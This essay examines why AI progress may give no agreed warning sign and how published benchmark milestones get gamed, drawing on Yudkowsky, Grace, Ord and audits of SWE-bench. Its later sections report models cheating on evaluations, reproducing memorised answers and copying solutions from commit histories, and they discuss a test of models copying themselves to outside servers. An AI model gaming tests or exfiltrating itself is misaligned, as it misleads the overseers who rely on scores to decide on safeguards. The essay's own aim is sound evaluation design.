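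Yudkowsky's explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look panicky over nothing, so each student tries to seem calm while checking the faces of the others, who are doing the same. He thinks a fire alarm gets people to leave by making it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable, so they don't have to feel embarrassed. He considers an alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, because he can't recall ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a real fire.

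He offers a way to check whether one's hesitation about AI is of this kind. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of general AI within some number of years may feel too uncertain to support a particular policy. They can then imagine that everyone else also believes 50% and thinks the policy is right at that probability. If supporting it now feels comfortable, their doubts were about what other people think, since the probability hasn't changed.

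On this account, a milestone can be strong evidence and still fail as an alarm. A result that raises every expert's estimate from 20% to 43% may change very little if each expects the others to laugh. This is a reason to want agreement in advance, since it could make reacting socially acceptable in a way that evidence alone doesn't. Yudkowsky also claims that people won't reach such an agreement, and most of the essay is about why.

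### Why experts may not see it coming

Yudkowsky argues that the signs of a coming breakthrough look obvious only in hindsight. Newspapers of the time show that people either didn't notice the signs or didn't know which ones mattered. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but in 1942 he oversaw the first one.

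Yudkowsky grants that two striking cases don't show how often experts are this wrong, and that plenty of people must have said flight was fifty years away when it really was. But he argues that not seeing how to do something feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two.

A commenter on the essay compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the player correctly estimates that she will need 20 more rolls on average. If AI progress were like that, no milestone could give any warning, because there would be no intermediate steps.

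Suppose instead that general AI needs five breakthroughs in sequence, each taking four years on average. The expected wait is 20 years at the start but only four after the fourth breakthrough. Someone who knew that the number was five would have excellent canaries. Yudkowsky claims that nobody knows the number and that the next breakthrough won't reveal it. After the fourth breakthrough, the expected wait is 4 years if the total is five, but 44 years if it is fifteen. The maps that Cremer and Whittlestone later proposed are in effect an attempt to count the breakthroughs still needed. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can do this until almost all of them have been made.

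He also thinks most researchers are badly placed to judge how soon a breakthrough will come. A typical researcher goes by her own sense of how hard the problem is, but the date depends on the people who know the most. Fermi could see how to produce the first nuclear chain reaction three months before it happened, while a physicist outside the project probably still thought it was decades away when the pile was already running in Chicago.

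That sense of difficulty is also misleading because it reflects today's tools. Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter how far back they would have to go to find a time when everything the whole field could do with neural networks could be done by a single graduate student today in a week. The most common answer was five years. But engineers at the frontier will always find their work hard, because nobody pays them to do what a student can do in a week, so they will wait too long if they wait until it feels easy.

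One proposal for halting development would require a consensus of 70% of AI researchers, which would reflect what the average researcher knows. If the leading project works in secret, it could pass an agreed milestone without anyone outside finding out. Yudkowsky gives a significant probability to little visible warning before AI's equivalent of Hiroshima. A researcher who thought general AI was further off than he did answered that this was technically true but not probabilistic enough. That seems right, because an outsider who sees no signs should still somewhat lower her estimate that general AI is close, though by less than if every laboratory published its results promptly.

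### The silence at the conference

Yudkowsky argues that confident experts often have no model of AI progress at all, and cites as evidence the conference where a panellist picked Winograd schemas. Most of the panel had been agreeing that general AI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive accomplishment that they were very confident nobody could manage in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered, more tentatively than before. They also knew that if they picked something too easy, DeepMind might do it, because its head, Demis Hassabis, was present.

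Yudkowsky reasons that anyone who can tell what will be impossible in ten years should be able to make easier predictions about the next two. The inference is weaker than it looks, because he had asked for the exact limit of what would be possible. A doctor can be confident that a healthy thirty-year-old will be alive in two years without being able to name the mildest illness the patient won't catch. If Yudkowsky had asked only for something that would still be impossible in two years, "general AI" would have been a good answer.

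The silence does suggest that the panellists weren't used to saying what would prove them wrong. On this point, Yudkowsky's criticism helps the supporters of advance commitments, who want people to get used to saying so. One commenter, whose group occasionally surveyed machine-learning researchers, wondered about asking them all what their personal fire alarm would be, or what they were confident would not happen within a set number of years, so the group could follow up later. Another suggested also asking how much warning the chosen event would give.

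His other evidence is the survey mentioned earlier, in which two nearly identical questions about automation produced forecasts of 44 and 121 years. Yudkowsky thinks people give such inconsistent answers when they have to estimate something they can't estimate and have a sense of which answer is respectable.

The more mundane explanation is that earlier questions had pushed the second date back, and someone who knew the survey confirmed the details. The 121-year group had first dated the automation of four particular jobs, and then of an occupation that they expected machines to take over especially late. They could hardly then give an earlier date for "all occupations". The commenter who suggested this explanation still thought the gap was strong evidence that they hadn't spent five minutes thinking beforehand. Either explanation is a problem for anyone whose commitment is a date, since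 different earlier questions might have moved that date by decades.

### Why the first feats to fall are often the easy ones

Yudkowsky's most useful argument for anyone choosing milestones is that the first impressive tasks machines manage tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. He writes that if a program did something impressive in 1974, it was because the task had an easy solution, not because AI was so good then.

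Some invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Researchers list 100 tasks that all seem to require general intelligence. Thirty of them have a cheap route that nobody has spotted. By a certain deadline, programs succeed at 80% of the tasks that have a cheap route and 10% of those that don't:

| | Cheap route exists | No cheap route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks on the list | 30 | 70 | 100 |
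| Done by the deadline | 24 | 7 | 31 |
| Still undone | 6 | 63 | 69 |

Of the 31 successes, 24 are on tasks that have a shortcut. Someone who gave a task a 30% chance of having one should therefore raise that to 77% (24/31) when a program succeeds at it. Even if the researchers chose their list in good faith, most of the milestones that programs reached would mean less than the researchers had thought.

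The last row of the table is more encouraging, although Yudkowsky doesn't make this point. Only 6 of the 69 remaining tasks have a shortcut. If the same success rates held for a second period of the same length, about 4.8 of those 6 tasks would be completed, along with about 6.3 of the other 63, so the chance that a newly completed task had a shortcut would be 43%. Tasks that remain undone after years of serious effort are therefore better milestones than tasks that merely sound hard. If nobody has tried a task, the fact that it remains undone is little evidence that it has no shortcut.

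It also helps to look at how the program works. Yudkowsky found AlphaGo more significant than Deep Blue because the paper on AlphaGo's design described fairly general techniques applied to Go, whereas Deep Blue's methods were hard to use for anything else. Suppose a general-looking method is five times as likely if the task had no shortcut as if it had one. Seeing such a method then lowers the odds of a shortcut from 24:7 to 24:35, a probability of 41%. A commitment could therefore require the developer to disclose the method.

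But someone then has to decide whether the method looks general, and a sceptic can always call it narrow. Yudkowsky writes that if people could watch a thousand Earths develop AI, they could count how often an AI Go champion comes ten years before general AI. With only one Earth, where general AI hasn't arrived yet, they can't settle the argument that way. He infers that people won't know any sign short of general AI to be reliable, let alone know that everybody else will accept it.

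He adds that leading researchers have already published their criteria for believing that general AI is near. They will believe it when they can see how to build it with current tools, when their work stops feeling difficult, or when a system seems smart in ways that still feel magical to them. All of these would come at the very end or not at all. The magical feeling can also come too early. After ChatGPT appeared, a reader of the essay said it already seemed pretty smart in conversation and asked whether it was general AI.

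### What people do when a real alarm rings

The fullest reply came from Katja Grace, who has helped survey machine-learning researchers about AI. Grace (2021) agrees with about half of the essay but thinks it misdescribes fire alarms in a way that matters. If ordinary fire alarms don't free people from embarrassment all at once, then the lack of such an alarm for AI is less of a disaster.

Grace's first point is that people often ignore alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with a smoke alarm added, the person who is alone jumps up to investigate, while people sitting with actors stay where they are. In another film, people who hear an alarm wait to be told what to do. Ten people died in the restaurant of a Woolworths shop in a 1979 fire. Grace quotes an evacuation expert who says that customers who had paid for their meals could hear the alarms but thought they had time to finish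 eating. Much of this evidence is anecdotal (she also collects tweets), and the professor behind the rerun never wrote it up.

Research on evacuations supports the same conclusion, however. In *Pedestrian behavior during evacuation from road tunnel in smoke condition*, a bus stopped in a tunnel and smoke surrounded it. The passengers talked about the smoke. When a siren started at 13 seconds, they became alarmed but stayed in their seats. The first nine got up at 27 seconds, after a recorded voice had told people to go to the nearest exit, and the next few followed 23 seconds later. They knew they were in an evacuation experiment, so passengers on an ordinary journey might have behaved differently. *The Relationship between Different Types of Alarm Sounds and Children's Perceived Risk* summarises earlier tests in shops, offices and a theatre, where voice messages also got people moving sooner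 and more reliably than alarm sounders did.

These results suggest that people respond more to an instruction than to a signal. Grace suspects that authority explains much of why people leave schools and dormitories when an alarm rings. A student who stays will have an argument with the university police, so leaving doesn't make her look frightened. The dean who wrote the rule isn't embarrassed either, because he wrote it before there was any smoke. Alarms also wake people who are asleep, and they give a nervous person evidence to cite besides her own sense of smell. Someone can also commit to leaving by saying beforehand that she isn't worried about the smoke but will go if the alarm rings.

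Most of these mechanisms can work a little at a time. People can raise a worry about AI more easily if they can cite a survey or a surprising new system, even if the survey doesn't persuade everybody. Grace thinks that people usually respond to danger by trading cautious remarks, watching how others take them and becoming more concerned in steps. In her example of the ozone layer, a small group worried and investigated, the US National Academy of Sciences supported their hypothesis in 1976, and bans on the chemicals responsible seem to have followed. Scientists' concern about recombinant DNA also began with a few people and grew, against opposition, until the Asilomar conference. The release of ChatGPT may fit this pattern too. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* notes that some people thought it had some features of a fire alarm, because it raised public awareness and more work on AI safety followed.

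She also questions the embarrassment theory. Students who had stayed in the smoky room said afterwards that they had taken the smoke for steam or air-conditioning vapour. Two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. In an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, people who heard someone having a seizure in another room were slower to help if they thought others had heard it too, even though nobody could see how they reacted. Fear of looking foolish doesn't explain their delay very well. If people are misreading the situation or leaving it to somebody else, removing the embarrassment won't be enough to make them act.

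One commenter thought that *Beyond fire alarms* had missed the main problem. The commenter argued that alarms that create common knowledge may well be rare in nature and that societies may suffer badly for it, citing COVID-19, the Challenger disaster, Chernobyl and global warming. These cases show that gradual concern can arrive too late, but they don't show that a lack of common knowledge was the cause, and the ozone bans count against the commenter's view. Grace concedes the most relevant point in a footnote, where she says she suspects that people will jointly decide to act on AI too late. She and Yudkowsky disagree more about how groups come to take a danger seriously than about whether people will do so in time with AI.

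### Training people to respond

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay concluded that if people leave buildings because somebody drilled them as children, a signal doesn't have to be clear to be effective. The commenter suggested picking a somewhat arbitrary advance in AI and training people to change what they do when it occurs. On this view, expert disagreement about the advance's significance wouldn't matter much, just as people leaving a school don't need to believe there is a fire.

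How people respond to alarms at work and at home offers some support for this. *Evacuation behaviors and emergency communications* reports that people may take up to nine minutes longer to respond in residential drills than in office drills. Training may explain the difference, but alarms may also be harder to hear at home, and offices have fire wardens. However, *The effects of three environmental factors on building evacuation time* lists frequent drills and false alarms among the reasons people come to ignore the signal.

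The analogy is weakest on experience and authority. Almost everybody has seen a fire, but a commenter on Grace's reply doubted that an AI alarm would call anything to mind for most people. Nobody has the authority over competing AI companies in several countries that a school has when it orders its pupils outside. Rehearsal seems more feasible within one organisation. A company could practise what its staff would do if a model reached a stated score, including who would stop the training run and whom they would call. This would add practice to an advance commitment, and the rest of the world wouldn't have to agree on what the score meant.

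The commenter who suggested training also thought that an alarm to start working on safety may be pointless, because people should be doing that work already.

### The lead-time objection to Etzioni

Etzioni specified his canaries, unlike Yudkowsky's opponents, who were waiting for an unspecified sign. The main objection was that the canaries would give too little notice. In a paragraph-by-paragraph response, Daniel Kokotajlo accepted several of them, agreeing that a program that frames its own learning problems, or one that does a doctor's whole job, would be a sign of human-level AI. But he thought human-level AI would probably be very close by then, and he asked why preparation should begin so late.

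Kokotajlo illustrated this with pandemics. Someone could argue that governments needn't fund disease control in advance, because a local outbreak will always precede a global one and they can start spending then. He was writing in early 2020, when the spread of COVID-19 made the flaw in this argument easy to see. He also thought Etzioni underestimated the work required, because the existing literature explained at length why off-switches and red lines wouldn't suffice.

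A commenter on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, broke Etzioni's argument into steps: human-level AI within a couple of decades is extremely unlikely; canaries will collapse before it arrives; there will then be ample time to make AI safe; therefore AI poses no significant risk of extinction. The commenter pointed out that the conclusion fails if there is even a modest chance that time will be short. If the safety work takes ten years and Etzioni is 80% sure that his canaries give at least that much notice, waiting for them still leaves a 20% chance that the work will be unfinished when human-level AI arrives, however far off that is.

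Another reader of Kokotajlo's response noted that researchers are pursuing many routes to general AI, and that some may lead to systems that are easier to use safely. It would be useful to know which ones before the field settles on a route. A warning sign that appears afterward would come too late to inform that choice, even if general AI were still several years away.

Canaries are therefore a bad signal for starting slow research, but they can still be useful. A government could fund the research now and use canaries to decide when to take measures that need only weeks, such as requiring inspections.

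### When the sign has a name

Yudkowsky's criticism of delay depends heavily on the sign being unspecified. He compares general AI to aliens who will land in thirty years, an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and says people who knew this would start thinking about it at once. He recalls from fundraising that people who planned to donate "next year" often had the same plan a year later. A person who has written down an event, a deadline and a response isn't putting things off in this way, or can't do so for long without others noticing. Yudkowsky recommends something close to such a commitment for those who insist on waiting. Every six months, they would spend a couple of hours on the best safety plan they can devise and publish it, so that a careless plan would embarrass them.

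Naming a milestone in advance does not, however, reduce the problems of selection, secrecy and the lack of any record to count from. A committed forecaster can at most allow for them in her likelihoods.

Yudkowsky also doubts that a warning sign would make institutions competent. He argues that a country careless enough to protect its bank accounts with nine-digit passwords won't become careful after the next leak, and that authorities who handle the prospect of general AI badly now will handle the warning badly too. An advance commitment would partly address this, because officials would choose the response in calm conditions and later only have to carry it out. But those most willing to sign are probably those already taking the problem seriously.

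He predicts that there will be no unmistakable sign that *everyone* knows and accepts, but many commitments need far less agreement than that. If four AI companies agree to stop training at a certain result, their agreement doesn't depend on whether a professor elsewhere finds the result impressive. Grace similarly argues that five people in a room can establish more easily than five hundred that a worry isn't embarrassing, and that if some small groups leave, the others may see them go.

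Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky sets a test for anyone who proposes an alarm. The proposal should argue convincingly how much time remains once the alarm sounds, and name projects that are worth doing then but *not* worth starting now. He expects nobody to pass. He may be right about research, since an early start costs little and the work takes years, but it may make sense to delay expensive restrictions. A government might reasonably refuse to halt all large training runs today and still agree to halt them if models began copying themselves onto outside servers. In the government's view, the halt would be worth making only after that sign, so it meets at least the second requirement.

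Grace ends by recommending this approach. She points out that fire alarms work because people built the detector and taught everyone what the noise meant. She recommends finding measurable benchmarks, before social pressures set in, whose importance doesn't depend much on anyone's judgement. Authorities should then endorse both the benchmark and the precautions to take, and somebody should regularly publish how far away the benchmark is. She doesn't name any benchmarks, and Yudkowsky's selection argument is about how hard they are to choose.

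### Ord's preference for vague milestones

The philosopher Toby Ord has a different doubt about crisp milestones. He thinks they measure the wrong thing. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) focuses on when AI will have transformative effects, because that is the deadline for people who want to influence how it turns out. Ord compares general AI to a cloud, because the idea is useful from a distance but becomes less useful as one gets close. He prefers to ask when AI could cause dramatic changes to civilisation. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress.

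In the discussion of *Broad Timelines*, a reader objected that these examples differ widely and that each is vague in its own way. People could argue for years about whether AI was capable of taking over, or whether someone was permanently unemployable or just out of work. Milestones like these would become less useful as they approached. Ord makes the same complaint about general AI.

Ord agreed that they were vague and might not coincide, but he knew of no precise definition that would serve the same purpose. His essay mentions one candidate, the year in which AI could replace people in 99% of the jobs that are now fully remote. Anyone can more or less check that. But a forecaster who used it would also have to forecast how that year relates to the deadline for making AI safe, and she would spend much of her effort on the last 1% of jobs. Some of those jobs might stay with people because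 of legal responsibility or personal relationships, which have no bearing on whether AI is about to transform the world.

This is a good argument about what to forecast but a weaker one about what to agree on, because a crisp milestone doesn't have to stand for the thing that matters. In the kind of commitment described earlier, the milestone and general AI are separate events, connected by the likelihoods. Ord wants to avoid the second forecast, which makes that connection, but writing it down is most of the value of the exercise. It is also fairly easy to avoid the difficulty with the last 1% by choosing 50% of remote jobs as the milestone.

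His objection does hold for what the milestone is supposed to signal. Two people may agree on when AI has taken over half of remote jobs and still mean different things by the transformation that this is supposed to signal. They would then change their estimates by different amounts and have no way of finding out who was right. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the newsletter edition of the essay, Ord warns that people may also have trouble with their own preferred term, even after AI has crossed their threshold for it.

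Ord doesn't propose waiting for the vague event either. His 80% range for transformative AI is 3 to 100 years, according to *Monday AI Radar 18*, and he wants people to prepare for the whole range, with some working on short-term dangers and others on projects that take decades to produce results. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from July 2026, lists treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual among the common errors. Yudkowsky would agree, though he would probably give less weight to the far end of the range.

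## The case that a published milestone becomes a target

Ord worries that a crisp milestone measures the wrong thing. But a milestone can also measure the right thing when people agree on it and stop doing so later, because AI developers also read the agreement and may aim for the milestone. Central banks ran into this problem in the early 1970s, when several of them set targets for monetary quantities that had moved steadily with inflation. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recount that in most cases the relationship then broke down. The economist Charles Goodhart described this pattern, now known as Goodhart's law, in 1975.

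Critics of published milestones draw two conclusions from the law. The first is that a published milestone stops being a useful warning, because developers can reach it without getting closer to general AI. The second is that publishing a milestone speeds up development of the capability it was meant to warn about. These harms partly exclude each other, since an hour of work aimed at a test either makes a system more capable or doesn't.

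### Ability and test-specific gain

A simple model separates the two:

score = ability + test-specific gain

Ability is the score a system would get on new tasks of the same kind and difficulty that nobody had prepared it for. Test-specific gain is the rest of its actual score, including the effects of remembered answers, practice with the format and luck. This gain can be negative if the test marks correct answers as wrong.

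Suppose a group names a score of 80 on a coding test as its milestone. The best system scores 68, with 65 points from ability and 3 from test-specific gain. Over the next year, its developer buys thousands of practice problems in the same format, adjusts how the system submits its answers, and leaves web pages about the test in the training data. The gain rises to 16 points and the score to 81, so the system reaches the milestone even though its ability is still 65.

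A forecaster sees only the total. The hypothetical researcher from earlier gave her milestone a 60% chance of being passed if general AI was near and a 20% chance if it wasn't, assuming that a system could pass only through ability. Suppose that when ability falls short, developers have a 50% chance of closing the gap with test-specific gain, whether or not general AI is near. The chance of a pass is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% if it is near and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.33.

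| Chance that test-specific gain makes up a shortfall | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Her estimate after a pass | Her estimate after a missed deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 | 43% | 11% |
| 25% | 1.75 | 30% | 11% |
| 50% | 1.33 | 25% | 11% |
| 75% | 1.13 | 22% | 11% |

The last column doesn't change because gaming the test turns the same share of misses into passes whether general AI is close or far off. A miss is still twice as likely if general AI is far off. Missing a published milestone can therefore still be good evidence that general AI is *not* close, because developers had every reason to reach it and failed. But misses become less common, and with these numbers the chance of one falls from 72% in the top row to 18% in the bottom row.

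She can allow for gaming when she sets her likelihoods before the deadline, but then a pass will hardly change her estimate. If she ignored gaming and publicly promised to move to 43% after a pass, she will have to break the promise or claim a belief that she no longer thinks the evidence supports.

### Four ways for the link to break

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways a measure can diverge from the goal behind it. All four can affect an AI milestone, sometimes at once.

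The **regressional** problem is that selecting for a high score also selects for luck and other noise. Suppose each system's score is its ability plus a gain specific to the test. Among current systems, ability averages 50 points and the gain averages zero, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The systems that score 80 will then have an average ability of only 65. If the gain's standard deviation is 5 instead, their average ability is 74. A milestone worded as "the first system to reach 80" is especially exposed to this problem, because the first system to reach that score is likely to have been lucky.

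Companies can also create this luck deliberately. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) cites an investigation of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors choose between answers from two anonymous models. The investigation found that some developers had privately tested many variants of a model and published only the best result. If a company tests 20 equally able variants whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score will exceed their true level by an average of 5.6 points.

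Manheim and Garrabrant think this effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest of the four to overcome, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. Both can be right, since a forecaster can't remove the noise but can discount a high score if she knows roughly how much noise there is.

In the **extremal** case, a relationship that holds for ordinary scores may fail for extreme ones. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than it was designed for. On a coding test, a system that scores 60 may well be more useful than one that scores 30. But many of the tasks that high-scoring systems still fail may have faulty answer keys, so further points would come from something other than ability.

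How bad this gets depends on how often very large gaps occur between the score and the goal, which here is ability. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the score further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign form, which occurs when the goal and the gap both follow bell curves and the goal varies more. The correlation between score and goal then fades at very high scores, but the goal still rises. They also construct a case in which extreme gaps are much more common than extreme values of the goal, and large gaps tend to occur with low values of the goal. In that case, pushing the score up drives the goal down towards its minimum.

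Leaked answers could produce something like that case, because a leak can add 50 points at a stroke while ability usually grows in smaller steps. Imagine that 200 systems have the ability to score at least 70 on a test, and one of them could score 99. Ten mediocre systems had all the answers in their training data, so they score 99 too. With a milestone of 70, 210 systems pass and 95% of them deserve to. With a milestone of 99, 11 pass and ten of them are leaks. Raising the bar, which is a natural reaction to a cheap pass, has made the sign much worse. (The theorems are about scores that can rise without limit, so they apply only loosely to a test that stops at 100.)

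In the causal form of this problem, a developer raises a score without improving the ability it was supposed to indicate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so length predicts quality, but a system trained to write longer answers won't necessarily write better ones. Similarly, a programmer who can fix a bug in unfamiliar code can usually also plan a project and notice when a request makes no sense, but a model trained on thousands of bug fixes may learn the first skill without the others. This can happen without anyone cheating, and the correlation may have been real among systems that nobody had trained for the test.

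In the **adversarial** case, someone with different aims may act on the knowledge that others are watching the measure. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant say may be a legend, British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people started breeding cobras to collect it. An AI company that wants customers or investors has a similar reason to make its score look good.

A milestone can also give companies a reason to hold their results down. Thomas and Uminsky describe how factory directors under Soviet production targets would fulfil the plan by 105% but never by 125%, since a large excess invites a higher target. Similarly, a company that has promised to stop training at a score of 80 would have a reason to report 79. Companies are therefore likely to raise false alarms when reaching a milestone brings prestige and to delay the alarm when it brings restrictions.

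### Two coding tests

SWE-bench is probably the best-documented case. It dates from 2023 and uses real bug reports and requests from 12 public Python projects. A system gets a report or request, along with the code from before a person resolved it, and has to change the code. It passes if the project's own tests, which it can't see, then succeed. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers came to routinely report Verified scores when they released new models.

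Progress on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned. Another task's tests covered three problems, although its description included only one.

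That is 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If a system needed inside knowledge to pass each of them, a system without it could score at most about 84%, and the best system had already scored 80.9%. A group that had chosen 90% as its milestone because 80% seemed too easy would then have set a target that a system could in practice reach only by memorising answers.

Models had memorised some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't mention, and the model's reasoning included information about that parameter from the software's later release notes. These 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the field's improvement in six months, though earlier models may have solved some of them too. OpenAI then had GPT-5 spend up to 15 turns per task prompting three models from different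 companies for memorised material. For some tasks, each model reproduced the human fix or details of the task text. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

Faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, so it is hard to tell whether 80.9% overstated or understated the best model's ability.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test that Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had introduced as "contamination-resistant". OpenAI's own probe had found fewer and milder leaks in it, but OpenAI withdrew the recommendation about five months later, in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A review in which AI agents did much of the checking found 200 broken tasks,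 and a separate review by engineers found 249. In the forum thread *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a contributor who independently audited the whole set judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a system that solved only the sound ones could score at most 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks. That doesn't prove cheating, because some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

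But this can't explain most of the rise. Even if the best system solved every broken task, it must also have solved at least 72% of the sound ones. The best system at launch could have solved at most a third of them. Memorised answers may account for some of that improvement, but the audits don't show that ability stayed the same.

Landgrebe and Smith come close to that mistake. They argue that general AI is mathematically impossible, and they use the February audit and Goodhart's law to reject benchmark scores as evidence against them. They attribute the gap between scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified and about 23% on SWE-bench Pro partly to Pro's use of private code, though they admit its tasks are also harder. But OpenAI gives 23.3% as the starting score on Pro's public tasks, so private code probably explains little of the gap. Their essay is also dated October 2026, three months after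 OpenAI reported 80.3% on Pro.

A doubter can raise Goodhart's law against any score. If she committed in advance, she would have to say which checks would convince her that a score was genuine.

### Models that aim at the score

In these examples, people did most of the aiming by choosing what to train on and what to report. The *Scaling Laws* paper of 2022 studied systems trained against a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people would prefer. It didn't cover adversarial manipulation by the trained system because models then weren't capable enough, but it warned that later ones might be.

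The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the rating firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code. These models could look up the answers during the test even if they hadn't seen them in training.

In June 2026, METR had trouble measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated, and it did not consider the figures robust. The model would have missed a milestone set at 40 hours, roughly a working week, under one scoring rule and easily passed it under the other two.

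An advance commitment that uses such a test therefore needs a rule about cheating. It would be better to record cheating as a separate milestone than to let it raise or lower the measured time horizon. Counting a cheated attempt as a failure seems the obvious way to measure whether the model can do the work, but finding a hole in a scoring system also takes ability. A government worried about losing control of AI may consider the cheating a more important warning than the time horizon.

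### Telling developers what to build

If nobody can game a test, a developer who wants a high score has to build the real capability. Reaching the milestone then still shows that the capability exists, but publishing the milestone may make the capability arrive sooner.

Cremer and Whittlestone admit that their canaries could become targets. When experts map the milestones and discuss which ones matter, they also improve the field's research plan. This risk is hard to separate from the method, because a capability qualifies as a canary when many others depend on it, which is also an excellent reason for a laboratory to work on it. Cremer and Whittlestone call for caution but keep the method, because they expect sharing experts' knowledge with the wider public to do much more good than harm.

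Newman argues that creating a good benchmark may itself speed up progress on the task, because it makes new models easier to evaluate and optimise. Engineers improve a system largely by trying changes and keeping those that help, and without a score they have to guess which ones do. A benchmark can therefore help even developers who don't care about the prestige of a high score.

Yudkowsky's 2017 panellists feared that if they named too easy a feat, DeepMind would take it up, but their fear doesn't show what DeepMind would have done.

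The same worry came up when Metaculus considered holding a widely publicised annual test of how general AI systems had become. A commenter objected that people are good at making numbers go up, so the event might speed up AI progress. At least three others working at or associated with the research group Rethink Priorities agreed, all with low confidence. Metaculus called the concern valid and said it shouldn't proceed until it had considered the consequences, probably with the help of forecasts, and consulted several disinterested parties.

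How much a published milestone speeds up progress depends on what developers would have done without it. Scores on SWE-bench Pro more than tripled in eight months, but companies sell coding tools and would have worked on coding anyway. Several writers have already publicly named memory as a weakness, so laboratories would probably learn very little from another list that includes it. The risk seems greater for capabilities that few customers pay for. For instance, a public, automatically graded test of whether a model can copy itself to outside servers would give anyone who wanted a model with that ability a way to train it. Organisers could announce that such a test exists and what would happen if a model passed, but keep the tasks secret.

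### Keeping the test ahead of the training

Private tasks protect most directly against memorised answers. OpenAI now favours tests like its own GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the results. It describes this approach as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. The tasks are also hard to keep secret, because a tester usually has to send them to the developer's servers. A commenter on Metaculus's proposal, who had held back an idea for a benchmark for fear that developers would optimise against it, suggested that companies might promise not to record such tests.

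Keeping a test private also makes agreement harder. Outsiders could audit SWE-bench Pro because they could read its tasks. If a private test has similar faults, a sceptic can't check for them and has to trust the people who run it, so she may reasonably refuse to be bound by their result.

Publishing half of the tasks would help. A tester could write 400, publish a random 200 and keep the rest private. Since the halves are equally difficult on average, the difference between a system's scores on them estimates how much it gained from the public tasks being available. This may work better than searching for leaks, because Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies which concluded that no method of detecting contamination is consistently reliable. The drawback is that small gains can only be detected with many tasks. With 200 in each half and scores around 70%, chance alone will often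 produce a difference of 5 points, so only a gap of more than about 9 would be convincing. To detect a gain of 3 points with the same confidence, the tester would need almost 1,900 tasks in each half.

The tester can also write the tasks after the developer finishes training the model, so that the answers can't be in the training data. The model may still have been trained on the format, and it may find answers online if it has internet access. By then the tester also knows what current models are bad at, and a sceptical tester could fill the test with those tasks. The commitment could prevent this by specifying in advance how to choose the tasks, such as taking the first 200 bug reports that certain projects resolve after the model's release. But raw bug reports make poor test questions, as both SWE-bench audits found, and if several engineers have to check each task, the model may be out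 of date before it has a score.

Metaculus proposed replacing the test every year. The organisers would run new tasks on the most general systems available, without telling developers the tasks beforehand. Developers can build knowledge of a fixed test into their systems, and the organisers wanted to measure how well a system copes with tasks its developers hadn't anticipated. They also wanted to score generality with a number instead of a yes or no, and to have forecasting questions that resolved within a year, so that forecasters would get regular feedback. One commenter thought the event could serve as the fire alarm that Yudkowsky says is missing.

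When the organisers replace the test each year, systems no longer take the one people agreed on. If the best system scores 80% in 2027 and 74% in 2028, the second test may simply have been harder. Someone who had committed to changing her mind at 80% could dismiss that score by saying the 2027 test was easy. The organisers could instead define the milestone relative to people, for example by requiring a system to beat the median of 50 professionals who take the same test. That would keep its meaning fairly stable, but the organisers would have to recruit and pay the professionals every year, which becomes very expensive when each task takes a week.

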